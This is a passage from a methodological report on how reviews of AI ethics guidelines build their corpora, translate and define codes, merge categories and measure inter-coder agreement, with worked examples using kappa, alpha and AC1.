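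A search by researchers from the region is a better test. Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025), who work at institutions in Kuwait, Bahrain and Dubai, searched government websites and academic databases for national AI strategies from the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Oman, Bahrain and Kuwait). Their paper, *AI Governance in the GCC States*, covers documents in English or Arabic from 2018 to 2024. They found one strategy for each country, although they also write that Bahrain lacks a comprehensive one. Jobin's corpus has a single document from these countries, by the government agency Smart Dubai. Timing accounts for much of the difference, since the number of Gulf governance documents jumped in 2024.

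The 2019 corpus probably overlooked Chinese documents. For Africa and Latin America, the more likely explanation is that relatively few guidelines existed and the inclusion rules left out other kinds of document. The situation has since changed, so the finding of near-absence is out of date.

Missing documents affect the list of codes as well as the totals. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, the Santiago Declaration and the African Union's AI strategy both emphasise preserving indigenous knowledge and cultural heritage. Neither Jobin's eleven categories nor Corrêa's seventeen include one for this. Researchers who derive their categories from the documents they collect will miss concerns that appear only in other documents.

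### How many missing documents would change the result

The following calculation is this report's own. It asks how many documents would have to be missing from Jobin's corpus before a principle lost its majority, meaning its presence in more than half of the documents. The worst case is that none of the missing documents mentions the principle. If *k* of *n* documents mention it and *m* more do not, its prevalence is *k* / (*n* + *m*). That falls to one half when

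*m* = 2*k* − *n*.

Privacy appears in 47 of the 84 documents. Adding ten documents that don't mention it would lower the share to 47 of 94, exactly half.

| Principle | Documents with it, of 84 | Missing documents that would end its majority |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 62 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 52 |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 36 |
| Responsibility | 60 | 36 |
| Privacy | 47 | 10 |

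At least some of the missing documents would probably mention privacy. If a quarter of them did, privacy would lose its majority if at least 20 documents were missing. If two-fifths did, at least 50 would have to be missing. If half or more did, privacy would keep its majority however many were missing. One of the capture-recapture estimates above put the total at about 154 documents, which would mean about 70 are missing from Jobin's corpus. Privacy would then lose its majority if 30 or fewer of the 70 mentioned it, and transparency would lose its majority only if four or fewer did.

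The Gulf strategies suggest that the missing documents might well mention privacy. Albous and colleagues found privacy and data protection in all six strategies, accountability and transparency in five each, fairness in four, and human oversight and safety in three each. Adding the six to Jobin's corpus would raise the share of documents that mention privacy from 56 to 59 per cent. The Santiago Declaration also covers privacy and transparency, because it adopts all ten principles of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. But national strategies and regional declarations are a special sample, and company principles in Arabic or Spanish might look different.

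Adding missing documents can also lift a principle above one half. Beneficence appears in 41 of the 84, just short of a majority. Three more documents that mention it would bring it to 44 of 87, and the well-known list of five leading principles would grow to six. There is some reason to expect this from Asian documents, because in the corpus of Corrêa and colleagues the category that combines beneficence and non-maleficence is among the top five principles in Asia, with 74 per cent, but not in Europe or North America. Transparency would keep its majority in the 2019 study with almost any plausible set of missing documents added, but it might lose first place. It leads justice and fairness by only five documents, so six missing documents that mention fairness but not transparency would reverse the order.

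### Translating a principle

Researchers can miscode a translated document if the translator's word differs in meaning from the original. Gornet and colleagues give this as a reason for excluding unofficial translations. Their example is the Chinese term usually translated as "harmony", a translation they say brings in moral and social preconceptions closer to the translator's than to the author's. The concern is reasonable because in Chinese politics the term recalls the official goal of a "harmonious society", which is partly about social order, while an English-speaking coder might file "harmony" under well-being or solidarity.

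But the document they name comes from an advisory board of the Japanese government, and Jobin and colleagues list it under Japan. Chinese and Japanese share many written characters, so Gornet's team may have had a shared word in mind. A reader can't check this, because the example includes neither the original word nor the passage. Recording both would let someone who knows the language check the claim.

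The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) reports comments by the scholar Graham Webster on a Chinese statement of AI principles whose English version keeps both meanings by writing "secure/safe and controllable" AI. If a translator chose only one of the two words, that choice would determine the code in any study that counts safety and security separately. It would not change the totals of Jobin's or Corrêa's team, because each puts both words under one heading. Webster also linked the phrase to wider trends in Chinese digital governance, a connection that a mark in a safety column would not record.

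European languages cause the same difficulty with accountability. The English text of Article 5(2) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation names "accountability" as a principle. The equally official French text uses *responsabilité*, which can also mean responsibility or liability, while the German uses *Rechenschaftspflicht*, a duty to give an account. A translator could therefore translate *responsabilité* in a French guideline as "accountability", "responsibility" or "liability". Jobin's heading covers all three, so the choice would not change the count, but readers could not tell from the count whether the issuer wanted a moral attitude, a reporting duty or a right to sue.

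The meaning of "fairness" can also shift. Albous and colleagues suggest that the Islamic principle of *adl*, which they translate as social justice, could guide the design of fair AI systems. Engineers often use "fairness" more narrowly, to mean equal error rates between groups. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of official Chinese and EU principles, warns that principles that look similar may differ in meaning and serve different goals. Two documents in the same language can also differ in this way.

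In the Gulf study, professional translators put all the Arabic documents into English, and the team then had the texts back-translated. A translator turns the English version back into Arabic, ideally without seeing the original, and the researchers compare the two Arabic texts. Where they differ, something has probably changed in translation. Albous and colleagues also compiled a glossary of key AI terms in English and Arabic so that each Arabic term would be translated the same way throughout.

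Back-translation is good at catching omissions and plain mistakes but weak on the cases above. If a translator turns *anquan* into "security", a second translator will turn "security" back into *anquan*, and the two Chinese texts will match even though the English is narrower than the original. A glossary can help if it records the ambiguity, for instance by noting that *anquan* may fall under either code and that the coder must decide from the surrounding passage. But a glossary with the wrong equivalent will repeat the error in every document.

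High agreement between coders doesn't rule out translation errors. Two members of the Gulf team coded the whole dataset and reached a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.78. They describe this as substantial. But if both coders read the same faulty translation, they can agree on the wrong code. A more useful test is to have one person code the Arabic and another the English, and compare the results code by code.

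### When English is enough

Gornet and colleagues had good reasons to work only in English. Word counts from different languages can't be combined in one table, and translating everything first would have mixed the translators' vocabulary with the issuers'. If one agency had translated thirty Chinese documents, the phrases it used most might have formed a cluster that looked like a Chinese view of AI ethics. The team admits that its corpus leaves out documents in other languages.

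Official translations are safer, but they are not a neutral sample of what a government tells its own citizens. An agency that translates a document into English usually wants foreign readers, and may choose what to translate and how to phrase it with them in mind. One of the Japanese documents in Jobin's corpus has "for International Discussions" in its title. An English-only corpus may therefore show more agreement between countries than their domestic documents would.

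Machine translation has made it much easier to include documents in languages other than English. A team can get a readable draft of a Portuguese or Arabic strategy in minutes, which is often enough to decide whether the document belongs in the corpus. Coding from such a draft is riskier, and none of the studies described in this section reports testing how translation affects the codes. The software might, for example, favour the stock phrases of English AI ethics and make foreign documents look more conventional than they are. Researchers could check by having a reader of the language code 30 original documents, having a second person code the machine translations, and comparing the results. They would also need two readers to code a few of the same originals, to learn how much readers disagree without translation. The same test would be necessary when a language model codes the original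 documents directly.

English-only work can support conclusions about English-language documents, but not claims about what the world agrees on or what a region has failed to discuss. A study of how American companies describe safety, or a comparison of vocabulary like MapAIE's, loses little by reading only English. Jobin's and Schiff's titles use the word "global" and Corrêa's uses "worldwide", although each team acknowledges its language limits in the text. Stating the languages beside the headline percentage would take only a few words, as in "transparency appears in 87 per cent of 84 guidelines, nearly all of them read in English".

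## Deciding what each code means

After assembling a corpus, researchers must decide which codes to use and what text falls under each. These decisions determine whether the study is valid, meaning that its codes measure what the researchers say they measure. If a code called "safety" mostly picks up rules about passwords, it is a poor measure of how much governments worry about dangerous AI, even if every coder applies it the same way.

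### Where the codes come from

Researchers can draw codes from the texts or fix them in advance, and most teams do some of both. The four members of Schiff's team read a small number of documents in August 2018 and drafted a list of codes. They tried the list on two documents, compared results, revised it and tried it on two more. They arrived at their 25 topics by adding, merging, splitting and redefining codes.

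Jobin and colleagues also began with the texts, but drew on academic ethics literature when they grouped their codes. Terms such as "non-maleficence" and "beneficence" come from medical ethics, so a guideline can count towards non-maleficence without containing the word.

Ryan and Stahl, in *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, relied much more on existing codes. They analysed 91 guidelines, 82 of them from the 2019 corpus, to find out what they ask of people who build or use AI. They started from the principles of the European Commission's expert group and then followed the sub-categories of Jobin's team. Their final table has the same eleven principles as that team's, in the same order. Reusing the headings suited their purpose, but the match doesn't confirm that AI ethics has eleven principles, because they sorted mostly the same documents into the same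 headings.

A fixed list of codes can miss concerns that appear in the corpus. To catch these, Schiff and colleagues also kept an open list, for each document, of topics outside their 25. AGORA has 77 codes. Arnold and colleagues adapted the ones for risks from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but developed the ones for governance strategies during the first months of reading laws.

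### Stated and implied meaning

A codebook also needs a rule on how much coders may infer. Schiff's team attributed a topic only if the text contained relevant keywords or the discussion was unambiguous. Under this rule, a statement that AI may harm some groups more than others counts as "inequality", but it counts as "vulnerable populations" only if the text names such a group. Arnold and colleagues similarly tell AGORA's annotators to code what a document states or "clearly and directly implies".

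Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, used a looser rule. They read 74 national and three regional strategies for underlying patterns, built a codebook of goals, approaches and principles, and reread every strategy to apply it. They copied the supporting passage for each code into a spreadsheet, then converted the codes to 1 for present and 0 for absent.

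Their own example, from Spain's 2024 strategy, shows how little text is needed for a code to be marked 1. One of the passages they cite is a remark that several Spanish universities have created graduate and master's courses in AI. They treat it as support for the policy approach "Support National AI Research" and for a narrower code about increasing the number of skilled workers and graduate students. But the remark describes something universities did, with no mention of the government paying for the courses, asking for them or planning to do anything further.

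Spain would have received a 1 even without this remark, because its strategy also mentions training grants and collaboration between public and private researchers. It is unclear how the study coded strategies that offered less. "Support National AI Research" is the study's most common approach, present in 71 of 74 strategies, but that total doesn't distinguish governments that committed money from those that only described their universities.

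The remark would also fit other codes in the same codebook, including "Invest in AI Higher Ed", the goal of building capacity "Through Skills" and a principle called "Increase AI Related Education". The published codebook has labels but no definitions, so a second team would have to guess how to code the Spanish universities.

### What merging does to a total

When researchers merge codes under one heading, a document counts if it contains any of them. Adding a code to a heading can therefore raise its total but never lower it. If *p* and *q* are the shares of documents that contain two codes, and *b* is the share that contains both, the merged share is

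*p* + *q* − *b*.

It can't be smaller than the larger of the two original shares, and if no document contains both codes it is their sum.

Jobin and colleagues group nine codes under the heading "non-maleficence": non-maleficence, security, safety, harm, protection, precaution, prevention, bodily or mental integrity, and non-subversion. This heading appears in 60 of 84 documents. "Trust", which has one code, appears in 28. Some of the gap probably reflects what the documents emphasise, but some of it must arise because a document can be counted under "non-maleficence" in nine ways and under "trust" in only one.

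Jobin and colleagues, who counted safety and security as part of non-maleficence, found about 1.5 times as many references to non-maleficence as to beneficence. They infer that the AI community puts preventing harm ahead of doing good, and suggest that a general human bias towards negative things partly explains this. In *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, Rudschies, Schneider and Simon coded 40 guidelines from 2016 to 2019, kept "safety and security" separate from non-maleficence, and found non-maleficence and beneficence each in 67.5 per cent of documents. The two corpora differ, so this doesn't refute Jobin and colleagues' interpretation, but it suggests that the lead of non-maleficence depends largely on whether researchers count safety as part of it.

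The formula shows how far merging could move a code in the data of Rudschies and colleagues. Safety and security appear in 30 of their 40 documents and non-maleficence in 27. A merged code would appear in at least 30 documents and possibly all 40, so it could rank anywhere from a tie with accountability for sixth place to first, ahead of transparency, which appears in 39. Its exact rank depends on how many documents contain both codes, which the published percentages don't show.

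Merging codes also combines different meanings of a word. Jobin's team separated two meanings of "integrity", placing bodily or mental integrity under non-maleficence and "acting with integrity" under responsibility. They were less careful with "trust", which they used for calls for trustworthy technology, advice on winning customers' trust and one guideline's warning against trusting AI too much. The first two differ because a company can win trust without deserving it, and the third opposes the second.

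### Why the leading principle changes

Transparency leads the 2019 count but not Hagendorff's or Fjeld's. In Hagendorff's preprint, privacy shares first place with accountability and fairness, and fairness appears in all 36 of the documents that Fjeld's team studied. Hagendorff's separate row for explainability may account for part of the difference, because it leaves fewer passages to count as transparency. Gornet and colleagues simplify slightly when they say that privacy prevails in these two reviews.

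Schiff and colleagues name social responsibility first among their five most prominent topics. They describe it as similar to beneficence, which is only sixth in the 2019 table.

Codes can also differ in the kind of thing they describe. Rudschies and colleagues point out that equality is a value, while auditability is a requirement that helps to achieve a value, yet guidelines and reviews call both "principles". Jobin and colleagues suggest that transparency may be so common partly because it is a condition for other ethical goals. An organisation that cares about fairness and one that cares about legal liability can both ask for it. If so, its first place in the counts indicates that it is useful for many purposes, not necessarily that organisations care about it most.

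Comparisons of reviews have the same problem as the reviews themselves. Rudschies and colleagues compared four earlier sets of principles and found that only justice and fairness counted as core in all four. Even this match requires equating Hagendorff's "fairness" with the "justice" of the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues, who started from the principles of medical ethics. Gornet and colleagues compared a partly different set of reviews, counted any theme that was present rather than only core ones, and deliberately grouped similar themes. They found five themes in every review: privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability and safety.

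Part of the gap between one and five comes from a single table cell. Rudschies and colleagues left the entry for safety and security blank in their column for Jobin's team, although the team's non-maleficence heading includes both terms. Gornet and colleagues saw that safety was under that heading and counted it.

### Mentions, topics and provisions

The simplest way to score a document is to check it for keywords. Gornet's team searched the 436 documents in MapAIE for "AGI" and "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks, and found this theme in 7 per cent, or about 30. Anyone can easily repeat a keyword search, but the result depends on the words and the matching rule. The team found fairness in 48 per cent of documents with a short list of keywords, 72 per cent with "fair" or "fairness", and 18 per cent (78 documents) with the keywords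 of the 2019 study's heading. The last list contains "fairness" and more than a dozen other terms, so it should have found more documents than the others. The team presumably applied a stricter rule to it, such as a minimum number of occurrences.

With the 2019 keywords, Gornet and colleagues found trust in 279 documents and transparency in 257, whereas the original study had found transparency in more documents than trust. They note that some of the keywords are very general, such as "showing" under transparency. A person reading the passage can decide whether the word fits the theme, which a keyword search can't do.

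In a presence-or-absence count, a coder decides whether a document covers a topic and records only yes or no. Schiff and colleagues instead score each topic from 0 to 2. A document earns a 2 only if it devotes a section or a principle to the topic, or does at least two of three things: define it, explain its importance, or recommend how to act on it. They judge this relative to the document's length, so one clear sentence in a one-page code can earn a 2.

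Averages on such a scale can make a difference in the number of topics covered look like a difference in depth, because they include topics that a document doesn't mention. Across the 25 topics, company documents average 0.76 and government documents 1.02. When Schiff and colleagues left out the topics that a document didn't mention, the averages for all three sectors were close together, at about 1.5 to 1.63. Companies covered fewer topics than governments, but in similar depth.

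A rubric of legal strength measures something else. A typical one gives 0 for no mention, 1 for a mention, 2 for a specific requirement or recommended practice, and 3 for a provision with some means of enforcement, such as fines or inspections. Two invented documents show how the four measures can disagree about AGI:

| Measure | A guideline with a section dismissing fears about AGI as unrealistic | A law that fines developers who can't shut down self-copying AI systems, without using the term AGI |
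|---|---|---|
| Keyword hit | Yes | No |
| Presence or absence | Present | Present only if coders accept implied meaning |
| Absent, minor or substantive topic | 2 | 0 or 2, depending on whether coders find the meaning unambiguous |
| Rubric of legal strength | 1 | 3 |

The first three measures never rank the law above the guideline. The first column is plausible, since Schiff and colleagues found that the documents that discussed AGI and existential threats mostly argued that the concerns were uncertain or unrealistic and should not be a priority.

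Under this rubric, a trivial rule backed by a fine scores 3, while a detailed voluntary policy can score at most 2. No document in a corpus of soft law can score 3, so the rubric does little more there than separate specific guidance from vague statements.

AGORA's annotators don't grade strength, but Arnold and colleagues have them code only the operative text (the provisions with legal effect). The annotators apply the same limit when they decide whether a document belongs in the archive. If a bill mentions the dangers of AI only in its opening findings, they don't code those dangers. This is a good rule for laws, but it is harder to apply to a list of ethical principles, which has no operative text in the legal sense.

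Operative provisions differ in force. AGORA's code for evaluation covers both text that requires evaluation and text that only encourages it. Separate codes record incentives such as fines, but when AGORA launched, its published codes applied to whole documents, so a law tagged for both evaluation and fines might fine people for something unrelated to evaluation.

### Three problems called safety

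In AI documents, "safety" can refer to at least three problems. Product safety is about systems that injure people in ordinary use, such as a delivery robot that hits a pedestrian. Cybersecurity is about attackers who break into a system or manipulate it. Loss of control is about advanced systems that act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and that those people can't reliably stop or correct. Rules for one of these problems may do little for the others. A robot that passes a braking test can still be easy to hack, and neither a braking test nor a firewall is evidence that an advanced system would let people switch it off.

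The non-maleficence heading from 2019 covers all three. The 60 documents counted under it include OpenAI's charter, which is about AGI, and a report on automated driving from an ethics commission of the German transport ministry. Jobin and colleagues cite the two together as guidelines that call for industry standards to prevent harm. The meanings of harm they list are mainly discrimination, violation of privacy and bodily injury, and loss of control over AI isn't among the less frequent ones either. The 60 documents are therefore very weak evidence of concern about loss of control.

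Schiff and colleagues coded safety and reliability separately from AGI and existential threats. The first was among the five most prominent topics and the second among the six that received the least attention. If they had merged the two, the combined code would still have ranked high, and the results would not have shown how little attention AGI and existential threats received.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's charts show the same effect at a finer level. They list attacks on AI systems and lack of robustness (systems that fail in conditions they should handle) as separate risks, and both are among the five that the most AGORA documents cover. Lack of robustness belongs to a broad domain called AI system safety, failures and limitations. That domain also includes multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact and are among the five least covered. A reader who saw only the domain's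 total could conclude that governments are dealing with multi-agent risks.

Several labels in Faveri and Bhasin's codebook refer to safety, including "Ensure Safety and Security", "Safe and Responsible AI" and "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks". Each pairs safety with something else, so counts of these labels can't show how many governments plan for any particular kind of safety.

Even a code that sounds technical can be misread. Someone interested in AI safety might count the laws with AGORA's evaluation code to see how many require safety tests. The example passage that Arnold and colleagues publish for this code orders the US Secretary of Defense to set performance objectives and metrics for incorporating AI into military platforms. This passage fits the code's definition, but it concerns evaluating how well the armed forces adopt AI, so it would be a mistake to equate the code with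 safety testing.

### Five provisions under two codebooks

Suppose five invented documents each contain one relevant provision. Codebook A has two codes, "transparency" and "safety", and counts security and control under safety. Codebook B splits safety into three codes and leaves transparency whole. The last column applies the legal-strength rubric.

| Provision | Codebook A | Codebook B | Strength |
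|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robots must stop when a person is in their path, and the city may fine operators who break this rule. | Safety | Physical safety | 3 |
| Operators should test AI systems for security holes every year. | Safety | Cybersecurity | 2 |
| We recognise that people could lose control of very advanced AI. | Safety | Loss of control | 1 |
| Companies must tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot. | Transparency | Transparency | 2 |
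| Banks must explain automated loan refusals, and the regulator may fine those that don't. | Transparency | Transparency | 3 |

Counting the documents gives two rankings:

| Place | Codebook A | Codebook B |
|---|---|---|
| First | Safety (3 documents) | Transparency (2 documents) |
| Second | Transparency (2 documents) | Physical safety, cybersecurity and loss of control (1 document each) |

Both tables are accurate, but a journalist could use the first to report that safety is the leading concern and the second to report that transparency is. Codebook B is not neutral either, because it splits safety but not transparency. If it also split transparency into disclosure and explanation, all five codes would tie.

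Scoring strength doesn't solve the problem if researchers have already merged different topics into one code. Under codebook A, the highest score for safety is 3, so a summary could correctly report that enforceable safety rules exist, even though those rules are about delivery robots. Only one sentence in the five documents addresses loss of control, and it acknowledges the possibility without calling for any action.

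### Letting readers check the codes

Readers can't judge a code's validity from a label such as "safety" alone, so researchers should publish a definition of each code that makes clear what it excludes. Arnold and colleagues define most of AGORA's codes and add example passages and keywords for the harder ones. They define harm to physical health or safety, for instance, as death, injury or a shorter life, so a data breach alone doesn't qualify.

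Borderline examples are more useful than clear ones, because coders rarely need help with clear cases. The rule on inequality and vulnerable populations from Schiff's team, for instance, shows where one code stops and the next begins. For national strategies, the codebook could include the remark about Spanish universities, with a note that a description of existing courses doesn't count unless the government commits to funding or expanding them. Another team might prefer the looser rule, but readers would know which one produced the total.

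If researchers record the supporting passage next to each code, as Faveri and Bhasin did in their spreadsheet, and release those records, others can check individual decisions. Schiff's team recorded page numbers, which takes less work and serves much the same purpose.

Researchers who merge codes should report the results from before and after the merge. The table by Jobin and colleagues lists the codes under each heading, which is more than many studies do, but it gives only one total per heading. Readers can see that non-maleficence includes safety and security, but not how many of the heading's 60 documents those codes account for. Schiff and colleagues released a public database that scores each document on all 25 topics, so readers can merge topics they think belong together and see whether the ranking changes. Splitting a merged total is much harder because it requires rereading the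 documents.

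## Measuring whether coders agree

Two people who follow the same published definition may still mark different documents. Inter-coder reliability is the degree to which people who code the same text independently reach the same result. If one careful reader finds loss of control in 12 documents and another finds it in 30, a study that used only one of them would publish a total that depended on which one it chose.

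Even codes that look factual can cause disagreement. *Achieving Transparency, Traceability, and Readability with Human-Coded Data* gives the example of counting the journalists a government has imprisoned. Coders have to judge how credible each source is and decide what the concept covers. Schiff and colleagues had a similar problem when they recorded what type of organisation had issued each document. Fine categories such as trade union or professional association proved less reliable, so they kept only public, private and non-governmental.

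### Running the test

Researchers usually start by training the coders, who read the codebook, code a few documents and discuss their differences. The four annotators on Gornet's team did this with ten documents. Researchers then draw a test sample from the corpus, preferably at random so that it includes ambiguous documents as well as clear ones. The coders code this sample without seeing each other's marks.

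Researchers then compute agreement for each code, because a single figure for the whole codebook, such as the kappa of 0.78 in the study of Gulf strategies, can combine excellent agreement on privacy with poor agreement on fairness. When agreement on a code is low, they read the passages on which the coders disagreed. They may then rewrite the definition, add a borderline example, merge the code with another or drop it. They test the revised codebook on new text, because the coders would remember what they had agreed about the old text.

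Some repeated testing of agreement is necessary, but every extra round is another chance to get a high score by luck. A team that tests five times and reports only the best round will overstate its reliability, so it should report every round.

Agreement can only be measured if coders work independently. A colleague who checks finished codes may be swayed by them and accept a doubtful one they would not have assigned themselves. Two coders who discuss their differences until they settle them always end up agreeing, so any agreement coefficient must be calculated from the codes they assigned before the discussion. Checking and discussion catch missed passages and mistakes, and probably improve the data more than calculating a coefficient does. But a study that reports only these steps hasn't shown how often its coders disagreed.

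People who wrote a codebook together share assumptions that it doesn't state, so they tend to agree more often than outsiders would. A stricter test is to give the codebook to someone who had no part in writing it.

### Four measures and one rare code

Suppose two coders read the same 100 documents. Each marks a rare code as present in five, but they have only two of those documents in common.

| | Coder B: present | Coder B: absent |
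|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: present** | 2 | 3 |
| **Coder A: absent** | 3 | 92 |

Percent agreement is the share of documents on which the coders made the same decision, which here is (2 + 92) ÷ 100, or 94 per cent. It does not account for agreement by chance. Two people who each marked five of the hundred documents at random would agree on about 90 of them, nearly always because neither had marked the document.

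The other common measures correct for this with the same general formula:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The measures differ in how they estimate chance agreement.

Cohen's kappa defines chance agreement as the agreement two coders would reach if each marked items at random at their own rate. Both coders here mark 5 per cent of items, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Observed agreement is 0.94, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.37.

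Krippendorff's alpha pools all 200 decisions. Chance agreement is the probability that two decisions drawn at random from the pool match. The pool contains 10 "present" and 190 "absent" decisions, so this is (10 × 9 + 190 × 189) ÷ (200 × 199), which is again about 0.905, and alpha is also 0.37. Alpha's main advantage is that it works with more than two coders, with missing decisions, and with scales like the 0, 1 and 2 that Schiff's team used. On such a scale, researchers can count a 0 against a 2 as a worse disagreement than a 1 against a 2.

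The statistician Kilem Gwet built AC1 on the assumption that coders guess only on some documents and that their guesses match half the time. The estimated share of guesses depends on how evenly the code divides the documents. It is zero if every document gets the same mark, and it is highest if half of them get the code. If *q* is the average share of documents that the coders mark, chance agreement is

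2 × *q* × (1 − *q*).

In the example this is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095), or 0.93.

The gap between 0.37 and 0.93 comes entirely from the treatment of chance. It disappears for a common code with the same percent agreement. Suppose each coder marks 50 documents and 47 of them coincide:

| Measure | Chance agreement, rare code | Result, rare code | Result, common code |
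|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | no correction | 94% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.905 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.905 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.095 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

A study has to name its coefficient, because a reported reliability of 0.93 could come from coders who rarely picked the same document for a code. If the two coders had never picked the same document for the rare code, AC1 would still have been 0.89, while kappa would have been slightly below zero.

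When a code is rare, kappa and alpha depend heavily on a few documents. If both coders had applied the code to three documents instead of two, kappa would have been 0.58, and with only one it would have been 0.16. A kappa of 0.37 from this sample is therefore a warning of low agreement but not a precise measure of it.

Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on codes with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8. But LibreTexts' *Coding Procedures* notes that no standard is universally accepted. A threshold of 0.8 is also far easier to reach with AC1 than with kappa when a code is rare.

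### Why rare codes need their own test

Readers often cite rare codes, such as AGI and existential threats in Schiff's study, as evidence that a topic is neglected. But a few coding mistakes distort the results most when a code is rare.

Suppose a coder marks every document that contains a code, but also wrongly marks 5 per cent of the documents that don't. If the code belongs in 60 of 100 documents, the coder adds two false marks and counts 62. If it belongs in only two, the coder adds about five and counts seven. Most of the second count is error, even though the coder was right about roughly 95 of the 100 documents.

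A small random test sample is unlikely to show whether coders agree on a rare code. If a code occurs in one document in 20, a sample of 21 will contain about one example on average, and about a third of such samples will contain none. If neither coder marks the code in any document, percent agreement and AC1 are perfect, but kappa and alpha can't be calculated because their formulas divide zero by zero. The same happens when both coders mark the code in every document, as they might have done with fairness in Fjeld's 36 documents.

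To test a rare code properly, researchers can build a second sample with more examples of it, using a generous keyword search and some documents that the search missed. The coefficient from this sample shouldn't be averaged with the others, because the search changes how common the code is and therefore the chance correction. The clearest way to report agreement is to publish the four cells of the table for each code. In the example, readers would see that at least one coder found the code in eight documents and both found it in two, so the final count after the coders discussed their differences could be anything from two to eight. Each coder's total was five, so comparing only the totals would have suggested perfect agreement.

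### What the studies did

The published record is thin. Only two of the following six studies report a coefficient, and they measured different things.

| Study | Who made the decisions | Coefficient reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff | The sole author | None |
| Jobin and colleagues | One researcher tagged the text, two grouped the tags | None in the methods |
| Schiff and colleagues | Two coders separately for every document, then discussion | None in the reliability section |
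| Corrêa and colleagues | Ten researchers with separate quotas, then one reviewer for all 200 documents | None |
| Gornet and colleagues | One annotator per candidate document, with a tenth annotated again | Fleiss' kappa of 0.712, for the selection of documents |
| Arnold and colleagues | One annotator and one validator per document | AC1 of 0.83, from 0.43 to 1 for different codes |

Jobin and colleagues write that two researchers independently conducted the content analysis, and their preprint presents this as a safeguard against subjective bias. But according to their more detailed account, which is the same in the preprint and the published article, the second researcher joined only to group the tags. At that stage, a second person can catch a tag in the wrong category but not a passage that the first researcher never tagged. The team also used reflective equilibrium, adjusting its general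 principles and its judgements about particular passages until they fitted together. This checks whether the categories are coherent, but it doesn't show whether another reader would have found the same passages.

The risk to the main totals is probably modest. The 84 documents have 444 marks across the eleven principles, supported by 1,180 tags, or nearly three per mark. Many marks would stand even if coders missed one passage. The total for solidarity is much more sensitive to error because it includes six documents.

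Schiff and colleagues did the most independent coding. Two people separately scored all 112 documents on 25 topics, which would have given 2,800 pairs of scores. They then spent more than 40 hours reconciling the differences and took unresolved cases to the full team. Calculating an agreement coefficient for each topic before reconciliation would have taken little extra work and shown readers which topics were hard to code. The first coder was the same person throughout, while the second rotated among three colleagues. This kept the coding consistent across pairs, but it also means that one person's habits could have influenced the coding of every document.

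In the first phase of the study by Corrêa and colleagues, ten researchers each had a separate quota of documents. If each document had only one reader, differences between readers could look like differences between documents. A single team member then reviewed all 200, and the team settled uncertain cases together. The researchers admit that evaluation biases may remain but say the results "all come from one source, consensually validated". Using one reviewer makes the coding more uniform, but a reviewer with an unusual reading of "dignity" would apply it to every document. Hagendorff also mentions no second coder, but printed every mark for every guideline, so anyone willing to read the 21 documents could recode them and calculate the agreement.

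Gornet and colleagues tested agreement on which documents belonged in the corpus, but not on the themes in them, which they found by keyword. A tenth of the candidate documents had a blind second reading. Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of kappa to more than two coders, was 0.712 for this sample, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.577 to 0.847.

Even with agreement this high, many decisions may depend on the annotator. If the coefficient refers to the decision to include or exclude a document, and the sample had the same proportion of included documents as the whole list, two annotators would have disagreed on about 14 per cent of candidates. That is roughly 100 of the 730, or between about 50 and 150 given the confidence interval. Using a different annotator might change the size of the corpus only slightly, because many of the reversed decisions would cancel out, but it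 would still change which documents were included.

In the most informative test of coding, Arnold and colleagues gave 21 AGORA documents to two separate pairs, each made up of an annotator and a validator, and compared the two sets of 77 codes. The design was sensible because AGORA's published codes also come from such pairs. It measured the whole routine, including the validator's check, without treating that check as independent coding.

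But the reported figures are inconsistent. The article gives an AC1 of 0.83 and a value of 91.4 for Guilford's g, which sets chance agreement at one half for yes-or-no codes. AC1's chance agreement can't exceed one half for such codes, so AC1 can't be lower than g. The figures make sense if 91.4 per cent is plain agreement, since g would then be 2 × 0.914 − 1, or 0.83. The lowest values fit the same explanation, since 71.4 per cent is 15 documents out of 21, and 2 × 15/21 − 1 is 0.43.

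If the labels did slip in this way, the true AC1 was higher than reported. An average AGORA document had about 10 of the 77 codes in 2024. If codes were as common in the test set, 91.4 per cent agreement corresponds to an AC1 of about 0.89 and a kappa of about 0.63. By any of these figures the pairs agreed fairly well overall, but on the weakest code they apparently disagreed about six documents in 21. Users who want to count a particular code need the agreement figure for that code, which the range alone doesn't give.

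Unreliable coding also affects comparisons between groups. *Enhancing Replicability and Reproducibility in Observational-Coding Research*, a tutorial for psychologists, explains that variation between coders shrinks measured effects. It deals with averaged ratings, but yes-or-no codes behave similarly. Suppose a topic appears in 60 per cent of government documents and 30 per cent of company documents, and coders miss it in a fifth of the documents that contain it and wrongly mark it in a tenth of those that don't. They will report 52 and 31 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 21. Bias can instead widen the gap. Coders can usually see who issued a document, and if they expect companies to be superficial, they may score company documents more harshly.

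### The interpretive objection

Many qualitative researchers reject agreement as a standard. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, psychologists who developed a widely used approach to finding themes in text, argue that a researcher's knowledge and perspective are part of the analysis, not a source of error. A lawyer and a computer scientist may notice different things in the same passage on accountability, and both may be right. Requiring them to agree can lead to a codebook that focuses on whatever is easiest to spot, such as keywords, at the expense of what the document means.

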